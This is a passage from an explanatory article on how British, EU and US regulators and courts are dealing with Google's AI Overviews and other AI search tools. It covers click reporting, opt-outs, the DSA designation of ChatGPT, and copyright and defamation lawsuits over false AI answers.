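That is about a third of their rate in Search overall.

The comparison with Search overall has another flaw. If an overview takes clicks from the ordinary links below it, it lowers the average that Google compares it with, which makes the overview's own links look better. Neither rate measures how many people would have clicked without the overview.

The reports also leave out details that publishers asked for. They combine AI Overviews with AI Mode and group searches into themes because, Google says, showing individual queries could compromise privacy. Google's help pages do not specify whether clicks on a Top Stories carousel inside an overview count as AI clicks. If they do, a newspaper could have a healthy click rate in AI features mainly because people click its ordinary headlines. AI features in Discover have a separate report. On most of the publishers'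 sites that Wilson-Beales checked, these features supplied a large share of impressions but a much smaller share of clicks.

The CMA also wanted publishers to be able to judge the quality of these visits for themselves, since Google has long maintained that AI features send better ones (Reid, 2025, *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*). Google now adds a tag to the web address when someone in Britain clicks through from an AI answer, so a newspaper can check whether those readers stay longer or subscribe more often. But if a reader copies the address and sends it to friends, the friends' visits carry the tag too (Southern, 2026, *Google's UK AI Click Tag Is Already Showing Up In Shared Links*). Publishers can correct for this by checking which site each visitor came from.

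### The European Union

In December 2025, the European Commission opened a competition investigation into Google's use of publishers' content for AI. According to Radsch, the Commission and authorities in Britain, Brazil and India were still examining Google's AI search in late November 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* that the Commission had asked publishers for their views on Google's opt-out by 28 August, and that their answers may influence whether it accepts the opt-out as sufficient. Like the British opt-out, the investigation mainly concerns publishers' lost visits and the terms on which Google uses their work.

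French publishers have been especially active in challenging Google over AI Overviews since the feature launched in France on 22 July 2026. In August, a press association asked the national competition authority to make Google pay for the content in overviews (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*). In October, five publishers' groups complained to the Commission, with evidence from the first months after the launch. Fines in the EU case can reach 10% of Google's worldwide annual revenue (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). Le Monde, however, had seen no early loss of audience.

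Payment can make up for the revenue a newspaper loses when readers stay on Google's page, but those readers still get the assistant's version of the news. A newspaper that opts out controls how its work appears but earns nothing from the answer.

The Commission has also ruled on Google's ranking in a separate case under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms. In July 2026 it found that Google favours its own services, including those for shopping, flights, trains and accommodation, over those of other companies (European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision* (2026)). The case is closer to the British rules on fair ranking than to the dispute over AI Overviews.

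Errors and manipulation come mainly under another law, the Digital Services Act (DSA). It requires very large search engines to assess and reduce the risks they create for society, including risks to elections, public health and media pluralism. It also requires them to undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data. Google Search and Bing have had these duties since 2023, and AI Overviews are part of Google Search.

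ChatGPT joined them on 31 August 2026, when the Commission made it the first AI chatbot to be designated as a very large online search engine. OpenAI had until the end of November to comply, according to *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI reports 159.1 million EU users of ChatGPT's search function, above the law's threshold of 45 million.

The new duties apply to that search function, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. If ChatGPT searches the web for news of the strike, the rules clearly cover its answer. It is less certain that they cover an answer given without searching, even though the reader may not notice the difference and that answer is more likely to be out of date. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect many such questions to remain open until the Commission starts supervising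 the service.

The DSA covers more of the risks than the British rules do, but less precisely. It sets no maximum error rate and does not specify which sources a company must use. A company could identify planted pages as a risk, adopt a modest filter and argue that it has done enough. Auditors and researchers with access to the company's data could then test that argument. So far, outsiders have had to do such testing by sending thousands of queries.

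### Lawsuits

American publishers have had less help from regulators. In September 2025, Amit Mehta, the federal judge who had found that Google illegally monopolised search, declined to order the company to give publishers a way to keep their content out of its AI products. No publisher had testified, and Mehta wrote that "there can be no cure without evidence to support it". Radsch argues that Agarwal and Sen have now supplied the evidence, though too late for that case.

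Publishers have also gone to court. Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone and Variety, sued Google the same month. It argued that Google makes publishers supply material for AI Overviews as a condition of appearing in search. The new opt-out weakens that complaint for the future but does not compensate publishers for earlier losses.

Other cases rely on copyright. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, largely over the use of its articles in training. Dow Jones and the New York Post sued Perplexity in October 2024, accusing it of copying their articles to write answers in its search-integrated assistant that people read instead of visiting their sites. They also accused Perplexity of attributing invented text to their newspapers.

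People and companies harmed by false answers have brought defamation claims. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 after an AI Overview falsely said that the state's attorney general was suing it. The company says it lost customers as a result. American law generally protects search engines from liability for what other people publish, but lawyers disagree about whether this covers text written by the search company's own model.

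In an earlier case, a journalist had read in a standalone ChatGPT answer that Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, faced accusations of embezzlement. The journalist did not believe it and published nothing, and in May 2025 a state court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT had displayed warnings that it could be wrong. A search company may find that defence harder to use, because an overview appears above the results to anyone who looks up a firm's name, including customers who are about to sign a contract and have no particular reason to doubt it. But the firm may have trouble proving what they read, because the next person to run the same search can get a different answer.
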